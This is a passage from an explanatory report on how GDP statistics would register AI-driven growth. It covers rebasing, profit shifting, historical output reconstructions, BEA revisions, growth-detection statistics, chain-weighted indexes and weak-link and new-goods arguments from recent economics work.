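Rebasing doesn't have to distort growth rates. A statistical office can recalculate earlier years on the new basis, as Nigeria did back to 2010, so that the figures are comparable. A false jump in GDP appears when someone compares an old figure with a new one. Undercounting can last longer, because a country that waits 20 years to rebase may record little of an industry that started after the last base year. In a country with outdated accounts, an AI boom might go largely unrecorded at first and then appear as a single correction to the level of GDP.

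Very high growth can also be a recovery. The economy of Macao, a Chinese territory that depends on casinos, grew by 75.3% in 2023, but it had shrunk by more than half in 2020 and was still about a fifth smaller than in 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu's rule compares output with its previous peak, so it would correctly exclude this growth.

Guyana's growth came from real new output, not from a rebound or an accounting change. The country started pumping oil offshore in December 2019 and sells it abroad. The IMF puts its real growth at 63.3% in 2022, and its GDP in 2025 was about 6.5 times its 2019 level. Growth outside the oil industry was much lower, at about 11.5% in 2022 according to the finance ministry, which is high but far from explosive. Part of the oil income also belongs to the foreign companies that run the fields. The IMF expects growth to fall to 1.1% by 2031.

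Guyana shows that a national statistical system can record growth of more than 30% a year for several years when output really rises that fast. Its growth is fairly easy to measure, though, because oil is counted in barrels and has a world price. Guyana added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth in 2022, because it has fewer than a million people.

### If AI profits move to a few small countries

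AI companies could repeat Ireland's experience on a larger scale. A company can transfer ownership of a trained model to a foreign subsidiary with a contract, whereas moving a car factory takes years. The subsidiary can then charge the parent company for using the model.

Suppose American AI companies earn $1 trillion a year in profit and move the rights to their models to Ireland, so that the profit counts as Irish output. Irish GDP, at roughly $700 billion, would more than double. American GDP would be about 3% lower than otherwise, enough to turn a year of 4% growth into one of less than 1%. This could happen without any researchers, data centres or users moving. A test of whether the United States is booming would be badly wrong for that year, and Ireland would appear to have had the first one-year doubling caused by AI.

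When a company moves profit between countries, the world total should be distorted less than the national figures, since one country's loss is another's gain. The two roughly cancel out at market exchange rates, but they may not at purchasing power parity (PPP). If a company moved profit from the United States to a country where prices are half the American level, each dollar would count as two. The IMF's growth tables also leave out Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which have long been popular places to hold intellectual property. Profit that moves there from the United States would drop out of the world total, and profit that moves from there to Ireland would look like new output.

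Errors like these can explain a few percentage points in one year, but not sustained growth of 30%. A company can move a given patent or model into a country only once, and growth returns to normal the next year, although the level of GDP stays high. To keep world growth at 30% through relocation, companies would have to bring in income worth more than a quarter of world GDP from outside the accounts every year.

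Other statistics provide simple checks on a country's GDP. American GNI would include most of the profit that American companies earn through Irish subsidiaries, so a widening gap between a country's GDP and its GNI would be a warning. Consumption, employment and electricity use also help show where production takes place. If a country's GDP rises by a quarter while all of these grow at their usual rates, the most likely explanation is that a company has moved its assets.

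### The world economy before national accounts

Testing claims about acceleration requires a much longer record than official statistics provide. The database behind the IMF's world growth figures starts in 1980, because earlier data are hard to verify. For earlier periods, most researchers rely on the work of the British economist Angus Maddison, which a group at the University of Groningen now maintains, or on a series that the American economist J. Bradford De Long put together in 1998.

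Maddison used national accounts where they existed and historians' reconstructions elsewhere. For rich countries, these give reasonable estimates back to the nineteenth century. A few places have better records, such as England, where economic historians have reconstructed output from 1270 onwards using farm and estate accounts, among other sources. For most of the world before 1800, researchers multiply a guess at the population by a guess at income per person. For the ancient world, Maddison assumed that most regions were close to subsistence, at about $400 per person a year in 1990 prices.

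De Long's estimates for early periods depend even more heavily on population. He assumed that populations grew faster when people were better off, and used population growth to work out income per person. His figures for 5000 BC therefore combine population estimates with that theory, and can't serve as independent evidence for it. He also made a second version in which growth since 1800 is about four times as large, to allow for the value of new goods.

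The population figures are uncertain too. Historians' estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 170 million to 400 million people for AD 1 and from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC. An error of a factor of two has little effect on the conclusion that the world economy has grown enormously since then, but it matters a great deal for dating a doubling of output, because annual growth of just 0.07% doubles output in a thousand years.

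AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) used this record to test whether a fast takeoff, in Christiano's sense, would be unprecedented. Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. The paper extended this test to any length of time by checking, for each n-year period in which output doubled, whether output had already doubled in 4n years or less before that period began. The data came from Wikipedia, whose main source was De Long.

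There were two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, although no earlier doubling on record took 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts considers the older case less clear because there are few data points, but thinks it probably holds. At the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The older case coincides with the start of farming.

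Another case was almost an exception. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. It doesn't count as an exception because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was a recovery.

Small changes to the data could remove the exception of 4000 to 3000 BC. World output had doubled over the previous 6,000 years. If nearly all of that growth happened in the last 4,000 years of that period, as farming spread, a 4,000-year doubling did come first and the pattern holds. Different population estimates could just as easily create new exceptions. AI Impacts also noted in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong", and the page does not mention a correction.

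If the older case is real, the closest thing to a fast takeoff in economic history came with farming, which changed how people produced nearly everything they needed. Someone who expects AI to bring a change of that kind could take this as a precedent, while someone who expects a slow takeoff can point to the 5,000 years since, in which AI Impacts found no exceptions to the pattern. The argument for a slow takeoff has better data, but only for the most recent part of that period. In Maddison's figures, the fastest doubling took about 15 years, from 1950 to the mid-1960s. Output had more than doubled between 1900 and 1950, within the 60 years that the pattern allows.

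## When the figures arrive, how they are revised, and how an acceleration would be recognised

National accounts are far more reliable than reconstructions of the ancient economy, but their newest figures are the least certain, and those would be the first to show an acceleration. BEA publishes its first estimate of American growth about 30 days after a quarter ends, then revises it for years as better data arrive.

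### The American calendar

BEA (2026) explains that the agency publishes GDP early and updates it on a fixed schedule rather than waiting for its most complete source, the Economic Census of American businesses, which is conducted only every five years.

| Estimate | When it appears | Main new data |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1 month after the quarter | Monthly surveys, with projections where data are missing |
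| Second | 2 months after the quarter | Fuller monthly data and early results from a survey of service industries |
| Third | 3 months after the quarter | The full services survey |
| Annual update | Every September | Annual business surveys, tax returns and government budgets |
| Comprehensive update | About every 5 years | The Economic Census, plus new definitions and methods |

Where BEA has no data for the advance estimate, it extends recent trends. This works well when growth is steady but tends to miss a sudden change, so the first estimate could understate an acceleration just as it begins.

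Services take longer to measure than goods because the Census Bureau's quarterly survey of service industries isn't ready in time for the advance estimate. BEA also uses that survey to estimate software investment. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), new survey results led the agency to lower its estimates of both health care and software spending for the fourth quarter.

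The annual update uses sources that take longer to arrive, and it usually revises about five years of figures. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists tax returns from 2023 among the new data, because those from 2024 were not ready. If the lag stays the same, tax returns for 2026 will not enter the accounts until September 2029. BEA also changes its methods at these updates. In 2026, it changed how it adjusts consumer spending on software, legal services and investment advice for price changes, so real growth could change even where the sales data had not.

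### How far the estimates move

Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, compared BEA's early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with its latest ones. Annualized real growth changed by an average of 1.21 percentage points, up or down, between the advance and latest estimates. The upward and downward changes cancelled out, so the advance estimates were not biased. Because growth is annualized, a typical revision changes the quarter's output by only about 0.3%.

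Most of the revision comes after the first three months. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) puts the average change at 0.5 points from the advance estimate to the second and 0.6 points from the advance to the third. Fixler and colleagues found that the third estimate still differed from the latest figure by 1.19 points on average, so a reader gains very little by waiting two months for it.

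The early estimates have become somewhat more stable. Until 2015, BEA had to project foreign trade and inventories for the last month of each quarter, but it now gets early data from the Census Bureau. The average change in nominal growth between the advance and third estimates fell from 0.70 percentage points in 2010–14 to 0.39 in 2015–19.

Revisions are much larger for the kinds of spending that an AI boom affects most. Between the advance and latest estimates, real growth changed by an average of 8.3 percentage points for business structures and 4.7 for equipment and intellectual property, which includes software, compared with 1.0 for consumer services. Early figures for data-centre construction or software spending are therefore less reliable than early figures for GDP as a whole.

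Revisions to individual quarters largely cancel out over longer periods. When BEA (2003) comprehensively revised its accounts back to 1929, average growth between 1992 and 2002 stayed at 3.2% a year.

Small revisions show that estimates are consistent, not that they are correct. Fixler and colleagues use the term "reliability" instead of "accuracy" because nobody can observe the true value of GDP. If a deflator missed most of the improvement in AI services and BEA never corrected it, all the estimates could agree and still be wrong.

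### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how BEA's estimates of annualized real growth have changed for four recent quarters.

| Quarter | Advance | Second | Third | After the September 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, fourth | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2026, first | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 2026, second | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2026, third | 3.4% | 4.3% | Due in late December | |

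BEA published its third estimate for the second quarter of 2026 on the same day as the annual update. *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (BEA, 2026) attributes the upward revision mainly to higher estimates of investment, consumer spending and government spending. *US economy grew a solid 2.2% in the second quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that the revision surprised economists, who had expected little or no change.

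The third-quarter figure rose by 0.9 points in four weeks, from 3.4% in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 4.3% in November. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) linked part of the increase to software and AI infrastructure construction. None of the changes in the table is larger than the long-run average of about 1.2 points, but they still matter when judging whether the economy is growing at 2% or 3%.

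A revision can turn a contraction into growth. BEA previously reported that the economy shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025, but Brown's chart of the updated figures shows growth of 0.1%. Companies had rushed to import goods ahead of new tariffs. In BEA's breakdown, imports subtracted 4.7 percentage points from growth in that quarter and added 5.0 in the next, when they fell back. Measured growth can swing like this when BEA records an import in one quarter and the matching spending or inventories in another.

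AI investment now causes similar swings. Wiseman reports that imports rose at an annual rate of 12.6% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of computer chips and other AI equipment, and took almost 1.7 percentage points off GDP growth. Business investment rose at a 9% rate. Some commentators prefer BEA's measure of private demand, which leaves out trade, inventories and government spending. It rose by 5.8% in the third quarter, but it includes spending on imported chips, so it doesn't measure how fast American output is growing.

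The figures can arrive late. The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and BEA had to cancel the first estimate for the third quarter, due on 30 October. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) came out on 23 December, 12 weeks after the quarter ended, and reported growth of 4.3%.

The shutdown also prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from collecting consumer prices for October, so BEA used the geometric mean of the September and November indexes. BEA estimated that the work federal employees missed reduced real fourth-quarter growth by about 1 percentage point. Those employees later received their full pay, so BEA recorded the same spending on fewer services, which counts as a price increase in the accounts.

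### Other countries and the world total

Other countries also publish early and revise later. According to the IMF's manual on quarterly accounts, monthly and quarterly surveys usually have smaller samples than annual ones, and annual figures may come from audited business accounts.

In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics publishes a monthly GDP figure and a first quarterly estimate about six weeks after the period ends, with fuller quarterly accounts after about three months. Each year it checks its figures against detailed tables of what industries buy from and sell to each other. In September 2023, this work led it to raise its estimate of growth in 2021 from 7.6% to 8.7% and to reduce its estimate of the fall in 2020 from 11.0% to 10.4%. The revision changed the estimated size of Britain's economy at the end of 2021 from 1.2% below its pre-pandemic level to 0.6% above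 it.

A world total takes longer because it needs figures from many countries. The IMF updates its world figures in January, April, July and October. Its July 2026 update included world growth for the first quarter, so a rough quarterly figure is available after three or four months. The January update has an early estimate for the previous calendar year, but most countries have not yet reported their fourth quarter by then. The first usable annual total comes in April, and it still includes IMF estimates for countries that report late. If the world economy began doubling every year on 1 January, it would be about 2.4 times its starting size when that year's total appeared the following April. National figures would give a much earlier warning.

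### Gross domestic income and nowcasts

Gross domestic income (GDI) should equal GDP, which makes it a useful cross-check, but it is never ready for the advance estimate because it depends on a quarterly census of employment and wages. BEA first publishes it with the second estimate, or with the third for the last quarter of the year. For the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew by 4.3% and GDI by 4.4%. A year earlier, the first estimates of growth were 4.3% for GDP and only 2.4% for GDI.

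Large gaps between GDP and GDI growth can persist after several rounds of revision. In December 2025, BEA's figures for the last quarter of 2022 still showed GDP growing by 2.8% and GDI shrinking by 2.3%. But over the 15 quarters from the start of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, GDP grew by an average of 2.4% and GDI by 2.1%. GDI is therefore a weak check on a single quarter and a much better one over several years. It would still quickly expose an error that made GDP appear to grow by 30% while incomes grew as usual.

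A nowcast is an estimate of growth in the current quarter, made before any official figure exists. The best-known American one is GDPNow, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which imitates BEA's method by estimating the parts of GDP from monthly data as they arrive. The Atlanta Fed's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent Wed, 26 Aug 2026* (2026) appeared more than two months before BEA's advance estimate. The advance estimate was 3.4%, far below the nowcast of 4.6%, but BEA later revised it to 4.3%. On 25 November, GDPNow's estimate of fourth-quarter growth was 2.9%, according to Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP* (2026).

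Nowcasts can provide an estimate of GDP two or three months before the official figure. They can't correct the official figure's flaws, because they are designed to predict what BEA will publish. They also rely on past relationships between monthly data and GDP, which might not hold if AI changed the economy very quickly.

### How soon a four-year doubling would show

Suppose the US economy has been growing at 2% a year and on 1 January starts growing at 18.9%, fast enough to double in four years. BEA's advance estimate at the end of April would show annualized first-quarter growth of only about 10%, because it compares average output in the first quarter with average output in the previous one, and the faster growth would have had little time to raise output in the early weeks of the year. At the end of July, BEA would report about 19% for the second quarter. By then, the economy would be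 about 11% larger than at the start of the year.

Revisions would be very unlikely to erase such a change. If they follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation of 1.56 points that Fixler and colleagues found, nine out of ten will be smaller than 2.6 points. Revisions might be larger at very high growth rates, which the US has rarely experienced. But even if they were five times as large, an estimate of 19% would probably be revised to between 6% and 32%, which is still well above ordinary growth.

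A single quarter of rapid growth would still not prove that explosive growth had begun. American GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, but only because the economy was recovering from its collapse that spring. Comparing output with its previous peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, rules out mistaking such a recovery for explosive growth.

### Why a rise from 2% to 3% takes years to detect

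It is much harder to tell whether the trend has risen by one point, because ordinary growth varies by more than that from quarter to quarter. In the 15 quarters from the start of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, growth had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If n is the number of quarters at the new rate, s is the standard deviation and d is the rise in the trend, a simple statistical test requires

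n = 6.2 × (s / d)²

The factor of 6.2 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a rise of one point, n is 6.2 × 1.7², or 18 quarters. The table also gives n for larger rises and for a standard deviation of 5.2 points, which Fixler and colleagues found for 1999 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic.

| Change in annual growth | Quarters needed, recent variation | Quarters needed, including the pandemic |
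|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 18 | 168 |
| 2% to 4% | 5 | 42 |
| 2% to 5% | 2 | 19 |
| 2% to 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 2% to 18.9% | 1 | 1 |

The second set of figures is too pessimistic for normal times, because a few extreme quarters in 2020 account for much of the variation. The first set is too optimistic, because it is calculated as if growth in one quarter were unrelated to growth in the next and economists knew the old trend exactly. In reality, recessions and booms last longer than a quarter. If economists had to estimate the old trend from ten years of data with the same variation, detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about eight years instead of four and a half.

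Someone who ran the test on each new quarter's figure would also get a false alarm about once every five years if the trend never changed. So some people will probably announce an AI acceleration too early, even if one is coming.

### How economists recognised the acceleration of the 1990s

American productivity growth picked up around 1995, as businesses invested heavily in computers. The acceleration was hard to see at first. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) found that economists changed their long-run forecasts only gradually, both in the 1990s and after productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

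In *Tracking the New Economy* (2007), the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich tried to find a faster way to detect changes in the trend of productivity growth. In their model, the trend switches between a high and a low regime, and they use the data to estimate how likely each regime is at any time. They concluded that the model would have detected the mid-1990s change within two years.

Productivity figures alone were not enough to tell a lasting rise in productivity from a temporary one, so Kahn and Rich also used consumption and workers' pay. Growth theory predicts that all three will follow the same long-run trend, so a lasting rise in productivity should also raise pay and spending, while a temporary one should affect them less.

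A simplified version of this approach can be applied to recent GDP growth. Suppose the trend is either 2% or 3% and quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 1.7 points around it. A quarter with growth of x% then multiplies the odds in favour of the higher trend by

exp[(x − 2.5) / 1.7²]

Growth of 4.3% multiplies the odds by 1.9, while growth of 0.2% cuts them by more than half. The seven quarters from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 together multiply the odds by only about 1.1, so someone who began undecided would still be undecided. In a choice between trends of 2% and 18.9%, one quarter at 18.9% multiplies the odds by about 200, even when the calculation includes the variation of the pandemic years.

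Kahn and Rich's two-year figure is probably optimistic for an unfamiliar change, because they built their model after the acceleration, when they knew roughly what it looked like. An economist in 1995 would have had to choose the right model and the right extra data without that knowledge.

### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity may also be misleading in the early years of a new technology, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a technology such as AI, companies have to retrain staff, reorganise work and develop new products. Much of this is investment, but national accounts mostly record it as an ordinary cost.

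Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity by 10%. The ten workers have created something valuable, but statisticians do not count it as output. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the company produces only 15% more than it did at the start. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

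Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate this effect for computers using total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labour and capital used to produce it. Once they counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

An error of that size could easily hide a modest acceleration. If the whole gap had built up in ten years, it would have lowered measured growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Explosive growth would be much harder to hide this way. For an economy doubling every four years to appear to grow by 3% a year, unmeasured investment in company reorganisation and other projects would have to reach 13% of true output after one year and 44% after four.

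The J-curve could also make a later boom look stronger than it is. When companies start to benefit from their earlier investment, official figures record the extra output but not the hidden capital that helped produce it.

### Does AI show up in American productivity?

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026 for businesses outside farming, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. BLS had first estimated 3.6%, and it raised the figure almost entirely because BEA revised output upward. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

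Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. It is about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier pace.

Economists disagree about how much of this improvement comes from AI. Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the American economy was starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI, as the J-curve predicts. Some later data fit his view, such as the 5.0% rise in productivity in nonfinancial corporations in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

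But the faster growth since 2019 is close to the 2.2% average since 1947, so it may be a return to normal after an unusually weak decade. The period also begins three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the early part of it. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

AI could also be raising output without making most workers more productive. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, and enthusiasm for AI has pushed up share prices. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics told Wiseman that growth increasingly relies on AI and on spending by wealthier households whose investments have risen in value. If businesses meet this extra demand with their existing staff, output per hour will rise for a while even if those staff never use AI. Total hours worked did not change in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with both explanations.

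## How real GDP weights goods that become cheap and goods that are new

AI will probably make some things very cheap while others stay expensive, and statisticians have to combine them all into one growth rate. They weight each good by how much people spend on it:

real growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g is the growth in the quantity of a good and s is its share of total spending. If a good makes up 10% of spending and its output rises by 5%, it adds half a percentage point to real growth.

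The rule is exact only for small changes. When a price collapses, the good's share of spending changes too, and the growth rate depends on which share statisticians use.

### Apples and brass

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). An economy produces only apples and brass. Someone discovers a much better way to make brass, so its price falls by 90% and people buy five times as much.

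| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 3 units at $1 | 3 units at $1 |
| Brass | 3 units at $1 | 15 units at $0.10 |
| Total spending | $6 | $4.50 |

At first-year prices, output grows 200%, from $6 to $18. At second-year prices, it grows 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Brass counts for much less in the second calculation because it has become so cheap.

BEA calculates growth both ways and takes the geometric mean, which is called a Fisher index. In this example, the index is √(3 × 1.364) = 2.02, or growth of 102%. The matching Fisher price index falls by 63%, and nominal GDP falls by a quarter.

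The result changes again if the improvement is gradual and statisticians measure it in small steps. Suppose the price of brass falls and its output rises at steady percentage rates through the year. Brass's share of spending then falls from a half to a third, and averages 41.5%. Since brass output rises fivefold, GDP rises by a factor of 5^0.415 = 1.95.

| Method | Growth |
|---|---|
| First-year prices | 200% |
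| Second-year prices | 36% |
| Fisher index, one step | 102% |
| Fisher index, two steps | 97% |
| Continuous chaining | 95% |

The same discovery can therefore look like a tripling, a doubling or growth of about a third.

### Why BEA uses chain-weighting

BEA used to value every year's output at the prices of a single base year, so measured growth depended heavily on which year it chose. When it moved the base year from 1982 to 1987, estimated average growth for 1982–88 fell by 0.3 percentage points a year, largely because computers had become cheaper. In 1996 BEA switched to chained Fisher indexes. *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (Landefeld and Parker 1997) explains that this removed a major source of bias.

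Under chain-weighting, statisticians first calculate growth between neighbouring periods and then multiply the results together:

real GDP in year T = real GDP in the reference year × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + g_T)

The reference year sets only the units. Moving it from 2012 to 2017 rescales the whole series and leaves every growth rate the same.

GDP measured at old prices would be a poor test of explosive growth. Wentworth guesses that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960, so at 1960 prices the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars. A GDP series at those prices would show an enormous boom, nearly all of it in transistors. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, similarly argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the old price of orange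 juice would explode, but most people's lives would hardly change.

### Does GDP mostly track the goods that improve least?

Wentworth tried to explain why American real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960. He guessed that a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one. He argues that technologies lose their weight in GDP as they become cheap, so over long periods GDP mostly tracks the goods that improve least. He concludes that smooth GDP growth in the past is almost no evidence that AI will progress smoothly. He argues that GDP would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would use prices from after the jump.

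This would be true if statisticians revalued all past output at today's prices. Under chain-weighting, they instead weight a good's growth by its share of spending at the time, and that growth stays in the series after the good becomes cheap. Wentworth discusses chaining only briefly. He thinks his conclusion still roughly holds, but concedes that very fast growth in one sector can raise GDP growth for a few years before falling prices reduce the sector's weight. Chaining is also more widespread than he assumed. Nearly all OECD countries use it, according to a later reader's summary of the comments on his essay.

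A good's share of spending therefore matters a lot. The table assumes that one good's share stays constant while its output rises and the output of everything else doesn't change.

| Share of spending | GDP growth if the good's output doubles in a year | Rise in the good's output needed for 30% GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | about 500,000-fold |
| 10% | 7.2% | 14-fold |
| 25% | 18.9% | 2.9-fold |
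| 50% | 41% | 1.7-fold |

If people spent a quarter of their money on AI services and the output of those services doubled every year, GDP would double every four years, even if nothing else grew. If they spent only 2%, the same growth in AI services would be hard to notice in GDP.

A good's share of spending depends on how much more of it people buy as its price falls. In Wentworth's example, people buy five times as much brass at a tenth of the price, so they spend less on it. If they bought 20 times as much, brass's share of spending would rise from a half to two-thirds. With continuous chaining, GDP would grow almost sixfold, and the good that improved most would dominate the figures.

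Both patterns have occurred with computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Trammell cites evidence that several important kinds of goods have followed the same course. People spend more on a good as it becomes affordable, and less once they have nearly as much as they want.

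Wentworth's conclusion therefore fits mature technologies better than ones that are still spreading. A large jump in AI could raise measured growth for several years, and later price falls would not reduce the growth already recorded. His example of a good AI can't make cheaper, old master paintings, also has almost no weight in GDP, because reselling an existing painting is not new production. Housing is a better example, because rents count towards GDP.

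### Cost disease and weak links

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how slow-growing industries can hold back an economy. Farms and factories produce more per worker as technology improves, and the prices of their goods fall relative to those of services such as live music. If people still want both, a growing share of spending goes to services. Economists call this "cost disease", and it can slow GDP growth even if no industry's growth slows.

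Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, apply similar reasoning to the tasks involved in production. They call a task a "weak link" if having more of other tasks can't easily make up for having too little of it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and weak links correspond to values below 1. When σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, output is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

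If Y₁ and Y₂ are both 2, output is 1. If a machine can then perform unlimited amounts of the first task, output rises only to 2, because the second task still limits it.

In a talk based on this work, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Charles Jones asked what would happen if the US had infinite software today. He answered that Americans would be only 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. In the simplest version of the model, in which the supply of every other task stays fixed, making a task with a share s of the economy unlimited multiplies output by

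(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of the economy) | Gain from unlimited amounts of half of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 512 times the output |

When σ reaches 1, the gain has no upper limit. Jones's figure of 2% corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports another of his calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, corresponding to a σ of 0.2. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main estimates, partly because a review of earlier studies put the average elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and σ in their model should be no higher than that elasticity.

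The 2% limit applies to what software does now. An AI system that replaces accountants or engineers takes over tasks that make up a much larger share of the economy, so the right-hand column is a better guide to what advanced AI could add. But the table leaves out any speedup in invention from automating research, which Jones and Tonetti include in their full model.

The official formula could also badly overstate a sudden change of this kind. Suppose software output rose a millionfold from one quarter to the next while its price fell by an even larger factor. Total output would be about 20,000 times as large at the old prices and almost unchanged at the new ones. The Fisher index takes the geometric mean of these two ratios, so it would show about 141-fold growth, although people would be only slightly better off. Statisticians would probably refuse to publish such a figure. If the change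 took years, chaining the index over many short periods would remove most of the error.

### How long could weak links delay an explosion?

Computers are Jones's main historical example. Jones points out that an ordinary desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

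Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, the country's total factor productivity would have grown 87% less between then and 2023. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve quickly. Better machines for the tasks already automated by 1950 would have added little by themselves.

The model also allows automation to speed up research, which leads to more automation. In one simulation, AI continues the broad historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, AI makes the whole economy improve as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in about 2060. No real economy could reach infinite income, but the result shows that explosive growth is still possible with weak links, though they delay it until machines can do nearly everything.

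Some of the data behind the estimates is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses automated in each period, a method they call "heroic measurement", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. On this view, the important questions are how fast tasks move from people to machines and when general-purpose robots arrive. Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they can't show whether AI has recently changed the pattern.

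If Jones and Tonetti are right, slow GDP growth would be real rather than a measurement error, because an economy with unlimited software and too few builders can't produce many more houses. GDP would be a reasonable measure of how much richer AI had made people, though a poor measure of what AI can do.

### How new goods can slow measured growth

Arguments about cost disease usually start from the premise that people must still do some of the work. Trammell argues that measured growth could be slow even if machines did all of it, because AI might also introduce new goods whose output grows slowly.

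In *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), an economy at first produces only food, and productivity in food grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from food in a day, so as food becomes plentiful they spend more of their money on music. GDP growth starts at 5% and gradually falls towards 1%.

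The table shows a case where food output grows by 5% a year and quartet output by 1%. At first, people spend equal amounts on both. Each time food output rises by 1% relative to quartet output, spending on food falls by 1% relative to spending on quartets.

| Years later | Food's share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

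Over the hundred years, food output rises about 130-fold but measured GDP rises only about fivefold. If nobody had invented the string quartet, people would have had the same amount of food and no music, but measured GDP would have risen about 130-fold.

The output of some new goods grows quickly. Computer chips were once new, and their output has grown much faster than that of live music. But Trammell gives two reasons why more variety could still slow growth. First, researchers have to divide their time among more products, so each product may improve more slowly. A fixed group of researchers who can raise productivity by 5% a year when they all work on one good might manage only 1% a year for each of five. Second, new goods start out expensive, and companies make few of them. Where companies learn mainly by producing more, the output of a new good may grow more slowly at first than that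 of a product they already know how to make.

In 2025, Trammell applied the argument to full automation, using the example of an economy that has one good and grows by 2% a year until a breakthrough automates all production and makes a second good possible. Productivity then grows by 30% a year for 14 years, and people use all the extra capacity to make the second good. After that, output of the first good doubles every year, but output of the second stops growing. The first good is 1/67 of spending, so GDP growth falls to 1.5%. Without the second good, growth would have been 100%.

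GDP would show the breakthrough in this example. It would grow 30% a year for 14 years before slowing, so any bet on a single year of explosive growth would be won before the slowdown. The example is a better argument against using GDP to judge the later years, when output of one good is still doubling every year but official growth figures look ordinary.

### Why the order of events can change GDP

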